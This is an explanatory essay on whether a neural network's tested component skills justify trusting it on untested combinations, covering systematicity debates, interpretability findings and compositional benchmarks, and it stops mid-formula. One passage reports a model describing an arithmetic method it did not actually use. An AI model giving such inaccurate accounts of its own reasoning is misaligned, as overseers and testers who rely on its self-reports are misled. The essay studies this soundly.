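# Whether a neural network's new behaviour is built from parts already shown to be reliable

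## The inference from tested parts to untested combinations

The argument from tested parts uses the tested reliability of a neural network's parts to judge how far to trust the network on a task that combines them in an untested way. If a network has passed tests of two separate skills, and a new task needs only those two together, then the network should manage the new task as well. Software engineers often reason this way about ordinary programs. They have little choice, because fifty operations make 2500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, and nobody tests them all. But nobody writes the parts of a neural network as a programmer writes the parts of a program, so it is an open question whether a given network has any that match the tested skills.

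### Networks, tokens and tests

A neural network takes an input in the form of a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large set of adjustable weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the resulting vector to the next layer. The vectors between input and output are called activation vectors, or activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output on some examples with the desired output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No one writes the steps that the finished network will follow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states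 that the strategies a model learns in training are inscrutable even to its developers.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a numeral. The model gives each token a vector, its layers combine information from different positions in the text, and it uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the model adds to the text before running again. If a model is asked for a one-token answer, it has to do all its work in the activations of a single forward pass. A model can instead write out intermediate steps over many forward passes before it answers, and researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. A reader can at least check the intermediate results that the model claims in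 its chain of thought.

The training distribution is the range of examples, with their relative frequencies, that the network saw in training, and the test distribution is the corresponding range for a test. The usual test draws new examples from the training distribution, so a high score is good evidence about further examples of that kind and much weaker evidence about any other kind. An untested combination may still have appeared in the training data. For large models there is usually no way to find out, since researchers cannot see what the models were trained on, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*.

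### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

People understand sentences they have never heard, and philosophers of language usually explain this by compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines compositionality as the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine its meaning. Someone who knows "book", "thieves" and "steal", and knows how English joins nouns and verbs, can work out what "book thieves steal" means. The idea extends to tasks. The result of "add 100, then double" depends only on what adding 100 does, what doubling does, and the order of the two.

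Two abilities usually count as signs of compositionality. Systematicity is the ability to think or say the structural relatives of anything one can already think or say. For example, a speaker who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Productivity is the ability to handle longer or deeper combinations than any met before. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses the example of "and", which a speaker who understands it can use to keep adding clauses to a sentence until memory or patience runs out. In machine learning, the corresponding ability is called compositional generalisation, which means succeeding on new combinations of parts that were familiar from training.

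All of these can describe either what a system does or how it does it, and people easily confuse the two. Vegner and colleagues therefore separate behavioural systematicity (systematic outputs on a task) from representational systematicity (internal states built from reusable constituents). A model can score well on a test of systematic behaviour by memorising, or by using a trick that happens to fit the test.

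The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the argument from productivity into three assumptions: a new sentence has constituents joined by rules; speakers know the constituents and the rules; and anyone who knows these can understand the sentence. That argument starts from the observation that people understand new sentences and infers the best explanation. The argument from tested parts starts from known parts and predicts a success nobody has observed yet. It therefore cannot use that success as evidence that the parts fit together, and it has to make explicit whatever the third assumption takes for granted in moving from knowledge of the constituents and rules to understanding of the sentence.

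### The argument in five premises

The following version is a reconstruction made for this report, and not a quotation from any author.

1. Task premise: the new task is, under some description, a combination of tasks on which testers have tried the model.
2. Mechanism premise: the model does the new task by means of the parts it used in those tests.
3. Stability premise: each part does in the new combination what it did in the tests.
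4. Combination premise: the model joins its parts correctly in combinations that nobody has tested.
5. Coverage premise: the tests covered the inputs that each part will receive in the combination, and the parts' error rates yield a bound on the error rate of the whole.

Conclusion: the model will do the new task correctly, apart from errors within that bound.

If one of the premises is false, the conclusion may still be true, because a model can get a new task right in a way that doesn't use the tested parts. But the tests of those parts are then no longer evidence that the model will succeed at the new task.

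### "Add 100, then double" in a program

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave language models eighteen two-step tasks. One task is to add 100 to a whole number from 0 to 999, then double the result. For 922, the first step gives 1022 and the second gives 2044.

Suppose first that a programmer writes this as two functions, one that adds 100 and one that doubles, and that both pass tests on every number from 0 to 999. The programmer then adds a line of code that calls the first function and passes its result to the second. Nobody has run that line, but the programmer has good grounds for trusting it, one for each premise. The task premise holds because the task is specified as "add 100, then double". The mechanism premise holds because the source code shows that the line calls the two tested functions and does nothing else. The stability premise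 holds because a function executes the same instructions whichever line calls it, provided that it does not depend on a stored value that another part of the program can change. The combination premise concerns how the line joins the functions. If the calls were in the wrong order, 922 would yield 1944, but the code shows that the order is right.

The coverage premise fails even here. The first function turns the numbers 0 to 999 into the numbers 100 to 1099, but the tests of the doubling function stopped at 999. One input in ten, including 922, therefore gives the doubling function a number it was never tested on. This would usually do no harm, but if the programmer had written the doubling function as a table with a thousand entries, it would pass every one of its tests and then fail on 1022. A hundred more tests would close the gap, and a programmer can see the need for them because the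 program shows exactly what passes from one function to the other.

### The same task in a trained network

Suppose testers use a language model instead of the program. They ask it to add 100 to many numbers and to double many numbers, and it answers correctly each time, but they have not yet asked it to do both at once.

The task premise still holds after this change, but it establishes less. Doubling first and then adding 200 gives the same results, since 2(x + 100) = 2x + 200; 922 becomes 1844 and then 2044. Khandelwal and Pavlick list this second route as legitimate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compositionality does not itself determine what the parts are: an analyst may treat "sleeps" as one unit or split it into "sleep" and the present tense. Compositionality therefore gives no reason to prefer either route. If the model takes the second route, the testers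 may have described the task correctly and still left half of what the model does untested, because tests of adding 100 and of doubling do not cover adding 200.

The lack of source code first becomes a problem with the premise about mechanism. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate number inside a three-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Their main technique, the logit lens, takes an activation vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final output step to it early, which shows which tokens that vector would make most likely. They applied it to cases in which the model had got both the single steps and the combined task right. In some of these cases an intermediate result appeared partway through the layers, followed by the final answer, but in others no intermediate result appeared. For "add 100, then double", the strength of the trace varied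 widely between inputs, so the model seems not to use a single mechanism even for one task it does correctly. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a present one, because the technique detects only what a layer holds in a form close to the model's output vocabulary, and the number 1022 might be there in some other form.

A network can carry out even a single step in an unexpected way. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one that estimates the answer's rough size and another that computes its exact last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. A tester who relied on that description might certify "adding the units" and "carrying" as the model's parts, although the researchers did not find those parts in use.

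The stability premise needed almost no argument in the program, because a function works the same way whatever calls it. A network's parts are not isolated like this. The activations at each layer depend on the whole prompt, and the setting changes what a part has to produce. If the task is only to add 100, the sum goes straight to the output, but if doubling follows, the network has to hold the sum in a form that the doubling step can use. Success at the first task is some evidence of success at the second, but does not guarantee it. Words have a mild form of the same problem. "Good" contributes something different to "good knife" and "good friend", an exception that even Fodor and Pylyshyn, the best-known advocates of systematic mental structure, allowed.

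Nobody can check the combination premise by reading a network the way they would read the line of a program that joins two functions. Asked to add 100 to 922 and double the result, a model that adds and doubles perfectly may still do the steps in the wrong order and answer 1944, or stop after the first and answer 1022. It also has to work out which operations to combine. In their main experiments, Khandelwal and Pavlick showed the models ten solved examples and left them to infer the rule. Models that had got both steps right still often got the combination wrong, even when the researchers added an explicit instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2."

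The program's gap in coverage at 1000 also applies to the network, and may matter more there. Numbers from 0 to 999 mostly form single tokens in these models, while a longer number may take two, so the network may receive 922 as one token and 1022 as two. Khandelwal and Pavlick closed this gap by testing the second step on the number that the first step should produce, which they could do because they knew that number. With a vaguer pair of skills, such as summarising a contract and then judging whether it is fair, a tester would have to guess what summaries the judging part will receive. Error rates help only once the tester knows what inputs the second part will receive. If each part then fails in at most one case in a hundred, the whole fails in at most two in a hundred.

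### The task's parts, the model's parts and their reliability

Much of the confusion over this argument comes from treating three claims as one: that the task has parts, that the model has matching parts, and that those parts are reliable. The first is about the task and would be true even if no model existed. For example, someone can establish that "add 100, then double" has two parts from the instruction alone, without examining a model.

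A model that does the task need not have two parts. A network could have stored a thousand answers: 200 for 0, 202 for 1, and so on up to 2198 for 999. It would give 2044 for 922 and pass every other test within the range, but it would contain no adder or doubler. Russin and colleagues retell a version of this case from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a toy language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has learnt a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. Nobody could tell the two speakers apart by testing them on those hundred sentences. Evans suggested introducing a new name in one sentence and seeing whether the speaker can then use it with the other predicates. The network would fail a similar test with 1000 as the input, because it has no stored answer for that number.

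The other way to tell is to look inside the network. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) investigates whether networks carry out subtasks in separable sets of weights or merely match inputs to learned templates. A trace of an intermediate result is much stronger evidence if changing it changes the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which would not have happened if the model had simply retrieved a stored answer to the whole question. The equivalent test for arithmetic would be to overwrite 1022 with 1032 inside the network and see whether it outputs 2064.

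A network can contain a part for each step of a task without those parts being reliable. Suppose a network that should add 100 to a number and then double the result contains an adder and a doubler, but the adder always adds 110. It turns 922 into 1032 and then into 2064, and every answer it gives is 20 too high. An investigator who opened up this network could correctly report that it does the task in two steps, but would be wrong to recommend it. Testing the adder alone would expose the fault at once. Testing the combined task might not, because if the second part doubled its input and then subtracted 20, every combined answer would be correct. The fault would then appear only when the adder was used with a different part. Asked to add 100 to 922 and then halve the result, the network would answer 516 instead of 511.

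A model can also have the right parts without using them. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on problems whose answers depended on recombining a few hidden variables. The model did well on problems like those in its training, and the researchers could read the variables from its activations. On problems outside the training distribution, the model did not use these variables, and it failed.

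## The argument from systematicity

Testers can seldom see inside a network, so it would help them to infer its parts from the pattern of its abilities. The best-known inference of this kind is about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people's abilities to think particular thoughts come in families, and that they do so because the thoughts in a family share parts. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network, or at least that calling it one does not explain how it thinks. If their inference also worked for trained networks, a tester who saw that a network's abilities came in families could conclude that the network reuses parts, which would support the mechanism premise.

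### Symbols and nodes

Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a neural network. They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, much as an ordinary computer does. Both sides accepted that minds contain representations, internal states that stand for things in the world. They disagreed about whether these representations have constituents, meaning parts that are themselves representations.

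To show the difference, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a symbol machine and a network that both infer A from "A and B". The symbol machine has a tape and one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape. The expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A", and the rule copies that part out. The same rule works for "C and D", and for much longer expressions of the same form. The network has one node for "A and B", a second node for "A", and a connection through which activity in the first causes activity in the second. The first node does not contain the second. Only the label "A and B" contains the label "A", and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. The network needs two more nodes and another connection to infer C from "C and D".

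Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can process symbols, since an engineer can build an ordinary computer out of network units. They thought the brain might well be a network of this sort. But they held that such a network merely implements a symbol system, and that the symbol system, rather than the network, explains systematicity.

Their argument has three premises. In these premises, aRb is the thought that a stands in the relation R to b (for example, that John loves Mary), and bRa is the thought that b stands in R to a (that Mary loves John).

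1. Anyone who can think aRb can also think bRa, and abilities to think generally come in families like this.
2. Representations with constituents explain why they do.
3. Networks do not explain it, unless they implement a symbol system.

Conclusion: at the level of thought the mind is a symbol system, and a network is at most what implements it.

### Families of thoughts

Fodor and Pylyshyn introduced the first premise by imagining someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. But native speakers can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so systematicity is a property of their grammar, not their vocabulary.

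Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the point from sentences to thoughts, because understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They also extended it to animals. A creature without systematic representations might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They called minds with such gaps punctate and held that none exist. A punctate mind might be able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts but none of the thoughts related to them.

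Inferential abilities also come in groups. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". A network could just as easily have one of these abilities without the other. It could even draw the inference from lists of one, three or five names but not from lists of two, four or six.

The older argument from productivity depends on the claim that people could in principle understand sentences of any length, which connectionists refused to accept. The argument from systematicity relies only on everyday observations about short sentences. But Fodor and Pylyshyn offered no experiments to support these observations, and about animals they wrote only that they were "prepared to bet". They also acknowledged that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Idioms are exceptions, since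 knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

Some critics deny that thought is systematic at all, and others say they do not understand the claim. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends it against both groups. *Why Are There Failures of Systematicity?* gives a more exact version, in which a person has one capacity if and only if they have the structurally related one. It adds that this holds "in general", which allows for the exceptions mentioned in its title.

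Fodor later took systematicity to be a contingent fact. According to *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025), he thought that a mind able to grasp only one of the two thoughts about John and Mary was conceivable, but that no such minds seem to exist. If systematicity is a fact observed in humans and other animals, a tester can't use the first premise to assume it in a trained network, which came about in a very different way. A network that answers correctly when told that John is taller than Mary might fail when told that Mary is taller than John, so the tester has to try both.

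### Symbol systems with gaps

The second premise is that constituents explain the families. Suppose "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the grammar can understand all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts work the same way.

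The explanation also requires each constituent to mean the same thing wherever it occurs, which is the stability premise's counterpart for minds. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. The connectionist cognitive scientist Smolensky had suggested that a symbol's meanings in different contexts might only resemble one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had described a kind of resemblance that would make such inferences valid. The same problem arises for a network whose doubling part does something only similar to doubling when its input comes from another part.

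The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa found a gap in the explanation that remains even when meanings are perfectly stable. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his argument. The example is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not "Mary loves John", "Jane loves John" or "Jane loves Mary". The machine can therefore represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, even though it builds its sentences from constituents that fix what the sentences mean.

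Adding recursion, which lets rules apply to their own results, does not solve the problem. A recursive grammar for negation guarantees that a machine that can write a sentence can also write its negation, the negation of that, and so on. These sentences form a family of a kind, but it does not include the sentence with John and Mary swapped.

One reply is that such a machine needs an extra rule to keep it from being systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that symbol systems can have gaps but say that such systems are systematic "by default". To block a sentence, a programmer has to sort the names into those that may come first and those that may not, which makes the rules longer. This is a good reason to expect few gaps from a programmer who prefers short rules. The reply does not settle whether evolution or the training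 of a network also leads to short rules.

Aizawa set a stricter standard for explanations, which *Categorial Compositionality* (Phillips and Wilson, 2010) illustrates with astronomy. Seen from Earth, some planets occasionally seem to move backwards. Ptolemy's theory, with the Earth at the centre, accounted for this by adding smaller circles to the planets' orbits. The only reason for adding them was that they fitted the observations. In Copernicus's theory, the backward motion follows from the fact that the Earth and the other planets all go round the Sun. A symbol theorist who adds the assumption that the grammar is systematic is in Ptolemy's position, because the rest of the theory is equally compatible with a grammar that has gaps.

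Phillips and Wilson's own explanation relies on the notion of a product from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them. Let L be the set of possible lovers and B the set of possible beloveds, each containing John and Mary. A product of L and B is a set P with maps p from P to L and q from P to B that meet this condition. For any set Z with maps f to L and g to B, there is exactly one map u from Z to P such that u followed by p gives f, and u followed by q gives g.

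The set of all four pairs of lover and beloved meets this condition. Without the pair in which Mary loves John, the remaining three are not a product, because if Z has a single member, which f sends to Mary and g sends to John, the map u would have to send that member to the missing pair. Phillips and Wilson derive products from a more general relation called an adjunction, which guarantees that the product exists and that any two versions of it differ only in their labels. On their account, systematicity follows without any added assumption.

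The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't rule out a mind whose grammar has only three of the four sentences. It shows only that such a grammar is not a product, so explaining why no such minds exist now requires explaining why minds form products. Phillips and Wilson treat the assumption that they do as the core of their theory rather than an addition to it, but others were not persuaded. *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, which also takes the categorical approach, reports that cognitive scientists still had no agreed explanation of systematicity.

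Aizawa's objection matters to testers because it separates the mechanism premise from the combination premise. A network might contain a reliable adder and a reliable doubler that both pass their tests, but have a route only from the adder to the doubler. It could then add 100 to a number and double the result, but not double the number and then add 100.

### Networks without symbols

The third premise attracted the most replies. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, connectionists in effect treat the mind's representations as a list, and a list can contain any collection of items. A network could therefore have a node for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John". Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to use separate features for John as the lover and John as the beloved had the same problem. If these features have no parts, they are no more related to each other than either is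 to the feature of having a handle.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1993) replied in *Connectionism and compositionality* that this argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbol system, and that it is then as systematic as that system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument makes no exception for such networks, so if it worked, it would show that they cannot be systematic either, which is false. Chalmers also considered reading the argument as a claim about any system without symbolic constituents, whether or not it is a network. That reading exempts networks that implement symbol systems, but it assumes from the start that only symbolic constituents can make a system systematic.

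Chalmers traced the mistake to the kind of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Their main example has one node for each concept. If such a network represents a sentence by activating the nodes for "John", "loves" and "the girl", it cannot show who loves whom. Making each concept a pattern over many units does change this, contrary to what Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked, because a pattern, unlike a single fixed node, can vary with the concept's place in the sentence. Smolensky's networks give John one pattern as the lover and a different one as the beloved.

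Chalmers also ran an experiment, using five words each for the subject, verb and object. These gave 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive counterparts like "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress each sentence into a vector of thirteen numbers and to recover the sentence from it. A second network learned to turn the vector of an active sentence directly into the vector of its passive counterpart. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50, and it got all 50 right. It did equally well from passive to active.

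The second network performed an operation that depends on grammatical structure without ever unpacking a sentence into its words. If it had merely stored 75 associations, it should have done no better than chance on the rest. The result is a counterexample to the claim that such operations need symbols, but a small one, because the training covered three fifths of all the possible sentences and every sentence had the same form. The compressing network had also learned all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so only the step from active to passive was new.

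In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) posed a dilemma for Smolensky. They argued that networks are no basis for a theory of the mind if they cannot account for systematicity, and that they are implementing a symbol system if they account for it through processes that respond to constituents. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argued that Smolensky's networks escape the second half of the dilemma. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still held that Smolensky's solution did not work.

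In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin also say that the problem is to explain how systematicity could be necessary, not to show that a network can be systematic. Smolensky may be able to wire a network so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa. But he could just as well wire one so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents zSq, an unrelated thought. *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* doubts that any other network of the time would have met this demand if Smolensky's did not.

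Chalmers thought that the argument from systematicity relied on the wrong alternatives. A human brain would also stop being systematic if someone wired it differently, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. The useful question is whether people would still be systematic if they had grown up in other circumstances. To answer it for networks, a connectionist would need to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and then give an account of development on which any reasonable upbringing produces that property. Chalmers said that connectionists had the property but not yet the account of development.

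Symbol systems also fail Fodor and McLaughlin's demand, as Aizawa's Turing machine shows, so the demand gives no reason to prefer symbols to networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* calls the original argument an invalid inference to the best explanation. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the original argument fails, but holds that its conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including Chalmers's.

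A tester can rely on a particular network if it has the property that produces systematicity, even if a slightly different training run would have produced a network without it. This is a weaker requirement than a theory of the mind has to meet. But the tester has to check the network itself, and check it again after any further training.

### Four sentences on a list

Goodale and Mascarenhas use a tiny language to show that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain more than systematic behaviour. The language has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could most simply store them as a list of four separate items, much as the speaker in Evans's example learnt a hundred separate facts. Its behaviour would be perfectly systematic, because it would understand every sentence that the two names and the relation can make. But nothing about the list explains why it has these four entries. If someone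 deleted bRa, the other three would work as well as before.

If every speaker of the language turns out to have all four sentences and no others, that needs an explanation, and the explanation has to mention a, b and R, which the list does not. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that each speaker does store a list, which is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language. They argue that having a complete set of abilities does not explain why the set is complete, and that connectionists had often supplied such a set when Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for the explanation.

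If a mind builds its sentences from a, b and R, a tester who sees it succeed with aRa, aRb and bRb has some evidence that it will also manage bRa, since those three sentences use everything that bRa needs. If the mind has a list of sentences instead, those successes are no evidence about bRa. The tester can test bRa directly here, but a larger language has too many sentences to test them all.

### What behaviour shows about representations

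Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases in which someone might try to infer systematic representations from behaviour. The distinction depends on whether the test is valid, meaning that a system can pass it only by using the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Passing or failing a test shows little if the test is not valid. Psychologists used to show animals two identical shapes and let them choose between another identical pair and a pair that differed. Some animals chose the identical pair, and researchers took this as evidence that the animals understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals were only responding to how varied the items were. A language model may likewise pass a test of new combinations because those combinations were in its training data.

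If a system passes a valid test, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues regard passing as evidence but not proof, and recommend looking inside the system to confirm that it has them. They add that a system that passed a valid test without systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge outright. But if such a system existed, testers could no longer take success on a valid test as a sign that the network reuses its parts.

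A system that fails a valid test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them. For example, a child who knows that a hidden toy still exists may be too distracted to look for it. In a network, an unsystematic later stage of processing can spoil the output of a systematic earlier stage. Something similar happened in Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer, which held the right variables but did not use them on unfamiliar problems.

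Testers rarely know that a test is valid, because they would have to rule out every other way of passing it, including ways nobody has thought of. A behavioural test can show that a network has gaps, and passing a valid one can be evidence that the network shares parts between tasks. Examining the network's internal states can give much more direct evidence.

### Where the dispute stands

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) still present the matter as Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma that networks either fail to be systematic or merely implement symbol systems. But researchers can now examine networks that handle many new combinations well. Millière and Buckner cite studies that found mechanisms inside transformers that tie items to their roles, and conclude that networks can learn systematic computations over vectors. They say it is still debated whether this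 amounts to implementing a symbol system.

Queloz thinks that the original challenge has lost much of its force, while Goodale and Mascarenhas think that nobody has met it. They disagree partly about experiments, including some that Goodale and Mascarenhas ran themselves, and partly about what the challenge was. Queloz's answer to Fodor is mainly philosophical and draws on Evans, who, like Fodor, believed that thoughts have structure. Someone who thinks that John is happy, and later that Harry is happy, uses the same ability twice, the ability to think of something as happy. Evans held that this is all the structure a thought needs, and that it does not require symbols in the head. On this view a thought's parts are abilities, which suits the argument from tested parts rather well because testers test abilities. But it leaves open whether a network uses one ability on both occasions or two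 that look alike.

Eponon and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They compare chain-of-thought prompting and training on human feedback to Ptolemy's extra circles, because these techniques improve the behaviour of networks whose basic design does not guarantee systematicity. They conclude that neither larger models nor gradual engineering will solve the problem. Aizawa's argument does not support so strong a conclusion. An architecture that permits both systematic and unsystematic networks may still yield systematic ones very reliably under the right training, much as human development seems to do. Ad hoc assumptions are a defect in a theory of why minds are systematic, but an added technique that works reliably is still useful in an engineered system. A tester has to establish that it works with new combinations too.

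### Coherence among judgements

Queloz also argues that the debate since 1988 has obscured an older and more demanding idea of systematic thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with the structure inside a single thought, which Queloz calls microsystematicity. Philosophers such as Kant were more interested in how a whole body of thought hangs together, which Queloz calls macrosystematicity. It has five dimensions:

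- consistency, or the absence of contradictions;
- coherence, which means that judgements give each other rational support;
- comprehensiveness, or the absence of gaps in what the judgements cover;
- principledness, which means that general principles cover the particular cases;
- parsimony, which means that there are few such principles.

A body of thought can be more or less systematic in this wider sense, whereas a single thought either has internal structure or does not. The five dimensions can also conflict. For instance, a body of ethical judgements may need more principles to cover more cases.

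A language model can have one kind of systematicity without the other. If it can represent both "Mary is older than John" and "John is older than Mary", it has the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn were looking for. If it asserts the first in one conversation and the second in another, it lacks consistency. Its ability to form both thoughts makes the contradiction possible. Most of Queloz's examples of what is still wrong with language models are failures of consistency, such as an explanation that conflicts with the facts or with something else the model has said. A test of whether a model can recombine familiar words would not detect these failures.

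### Systematic error

Suppose Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is sound and a network has every systematic ability they describe. The network can then represent bRa whenever it can represent aRb, but it does not follow that it can tell which is true. Queloz points out that people who believe that humans walk dogs can also entertain the thought that dogs walk humans without believing it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in a note that they wanted to show how a machine could reason coherently at all, not to portray human thought as supremely logical. They used valid inference as their example because logicians understand it best.

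A symbol system can also follow a bad rule consistently. Suppose the machine that writes P whenever "P and Q" appears on its tape also writes P whenever "P or Q" appears. From "Mary is at home or Mary is at work", it derives "Mary is at home", even if she is at work. It makes the same error with sentences of any subject or length whenever the first alternative is false and the second is true. Yet it meets both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions for a Classical system, because its representations have constituents and its rules respond to them.

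Something counts as a representation partly because it can be wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose brain goes into a certain state when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Saying that the frog has misrepresented a bee as a fly requires an account of what the state is for, which philosophers usually base on the history of selection or learning that produced it.

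Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for such an error in a language model. Suppose the model chooses a plural verb for a singular subject. The researchers read the subject's number from the model's activations and find it represented as plural. They then shift the activations towards the singular and change nothing else. If the model now chooses a singular verb, that is good evidence that it had represented the subject's number wrongly and that the later steps had correctly used that wrong result.

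Systematicity therefore makes test results more informative, but not better. When a network uses the same part in many combinations, a fault in that part will tend to appear in all of them, so testing one combination can reveal a problem with the rest. A tester needs only one well-chosen sentence to find the fault in the machine that mishandles "or". If the machine had a separate entry for each sentence, some right and some wrong, the tester would have to check them all.

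## Benchmarks of new combinations

To check how often reliable parts still work in new combinations, researchers can train a network on some combinations and test it on others. They mostly use small artificial languages so that they know exactly which combinations the network has seen. Frontier models now solve open mathematical problems, so the failures of small networks on these benchmarks illustrate how combining parts can go wrong but don't establish the limits of current systems.

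Most of these benchmarks count a part as familiar if it occurred in the training data. The argument from tested parts requires the model to have passed a test of that part. A network may handle a word badly even if it appeared thousands of times in training, so failure on a new combination counts against the argument only if the network can handle the parts separately.

### Familiar words in new positions

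Combinations can be new to different degrees. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) distinguished three levels of systematicity by where each word had occurred in the training sentences.

A network is weakly systematic if it can process new sentences after training on sentences in which every word occurred in every position the grammar allows. If the training sentences are "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", then "Mary loves John" is a new sentence, but Mary has already been a subject and John an object. A quasi-systematic network can also process sentences that contain other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", if each word in the inner sentence has occurred in the same position in a simple training sentence, as "Tom" does in "Jane saw Tom". A strongly systematic network can process sentences with words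 in positions they never occupied in training.

Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic. A child at the zoo hears "look at the otter", asks what an otter is, and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, even though the child has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

St. John and McClelland trained a network to work out who did what to whom in 2000 possible sentences, built from ten nouns and ten verbs in active and passive forms. They trained it on 1750 of the sentences, and it got 97% of the other 250 right. But each noun is the subject of 200 of the 2000 sentences. A noun would be missing as a subject from the training data only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 in the test, which is very unlikely if the researchers chose the test sentences at random, as Hadley thought they had. The 97% is therefore good evidence about how the network handles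 other reshufflings of the same words, but no evidence about how it handles a noun that appears in training only as an object.

### Five tests of behaviour

Hadley's levels apply to the positions of words in sentences. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) collects a wider range of ideas about compositionality from linguistics and philosophy and turns them into five tests.

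- Systematicity: the test combines two words, a and b, after training in which each occurred only without the other.
- Productivity: the test uses longer sequences than any in training.
- Substitutivity: the researchers replace a word with a synonym and check whether the network's output stays the same.
- Localism: they check whether the network treats a phrase inside a larger expression as it treats the same phrase alone. In arithmetic, 14 − (2 + 3) keeps its value if 5 replaces the bracket.
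- Overgeneralisation: they put exceptions to a rule into the training data and watch whether the network at first applies the rule to them anyway, like a child who says "goed" instead of "went".

The localism test comes closest to testing the stability premise. Hupkes and colleagues compare the network's output when it processes a whole expression with its output when they make it process the parts separately and combine the results. If the outputs differ, the network does not work out the whole from the meanings of its immediate parts, so tests of those parts are a poor guide to what happens inside the whole. The overgeneralisation test is unusual because a mistake is a good sign. A network that produces the equivalent of "goed" has evidently learnt a rule and not just a list of past tenses.

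### Measuring how new a combination is

Keysers and colleagues wanted a number for the difference between training and test data. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) they distinguish atoms, the basic elements of the data, from compounds, which are combinations of atoms. A good test, on their account, has the same atoms as the training data in about the same proportions, but compounds that are as different as possible. To compare two distributions they use the Chernoff coefficient:

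C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

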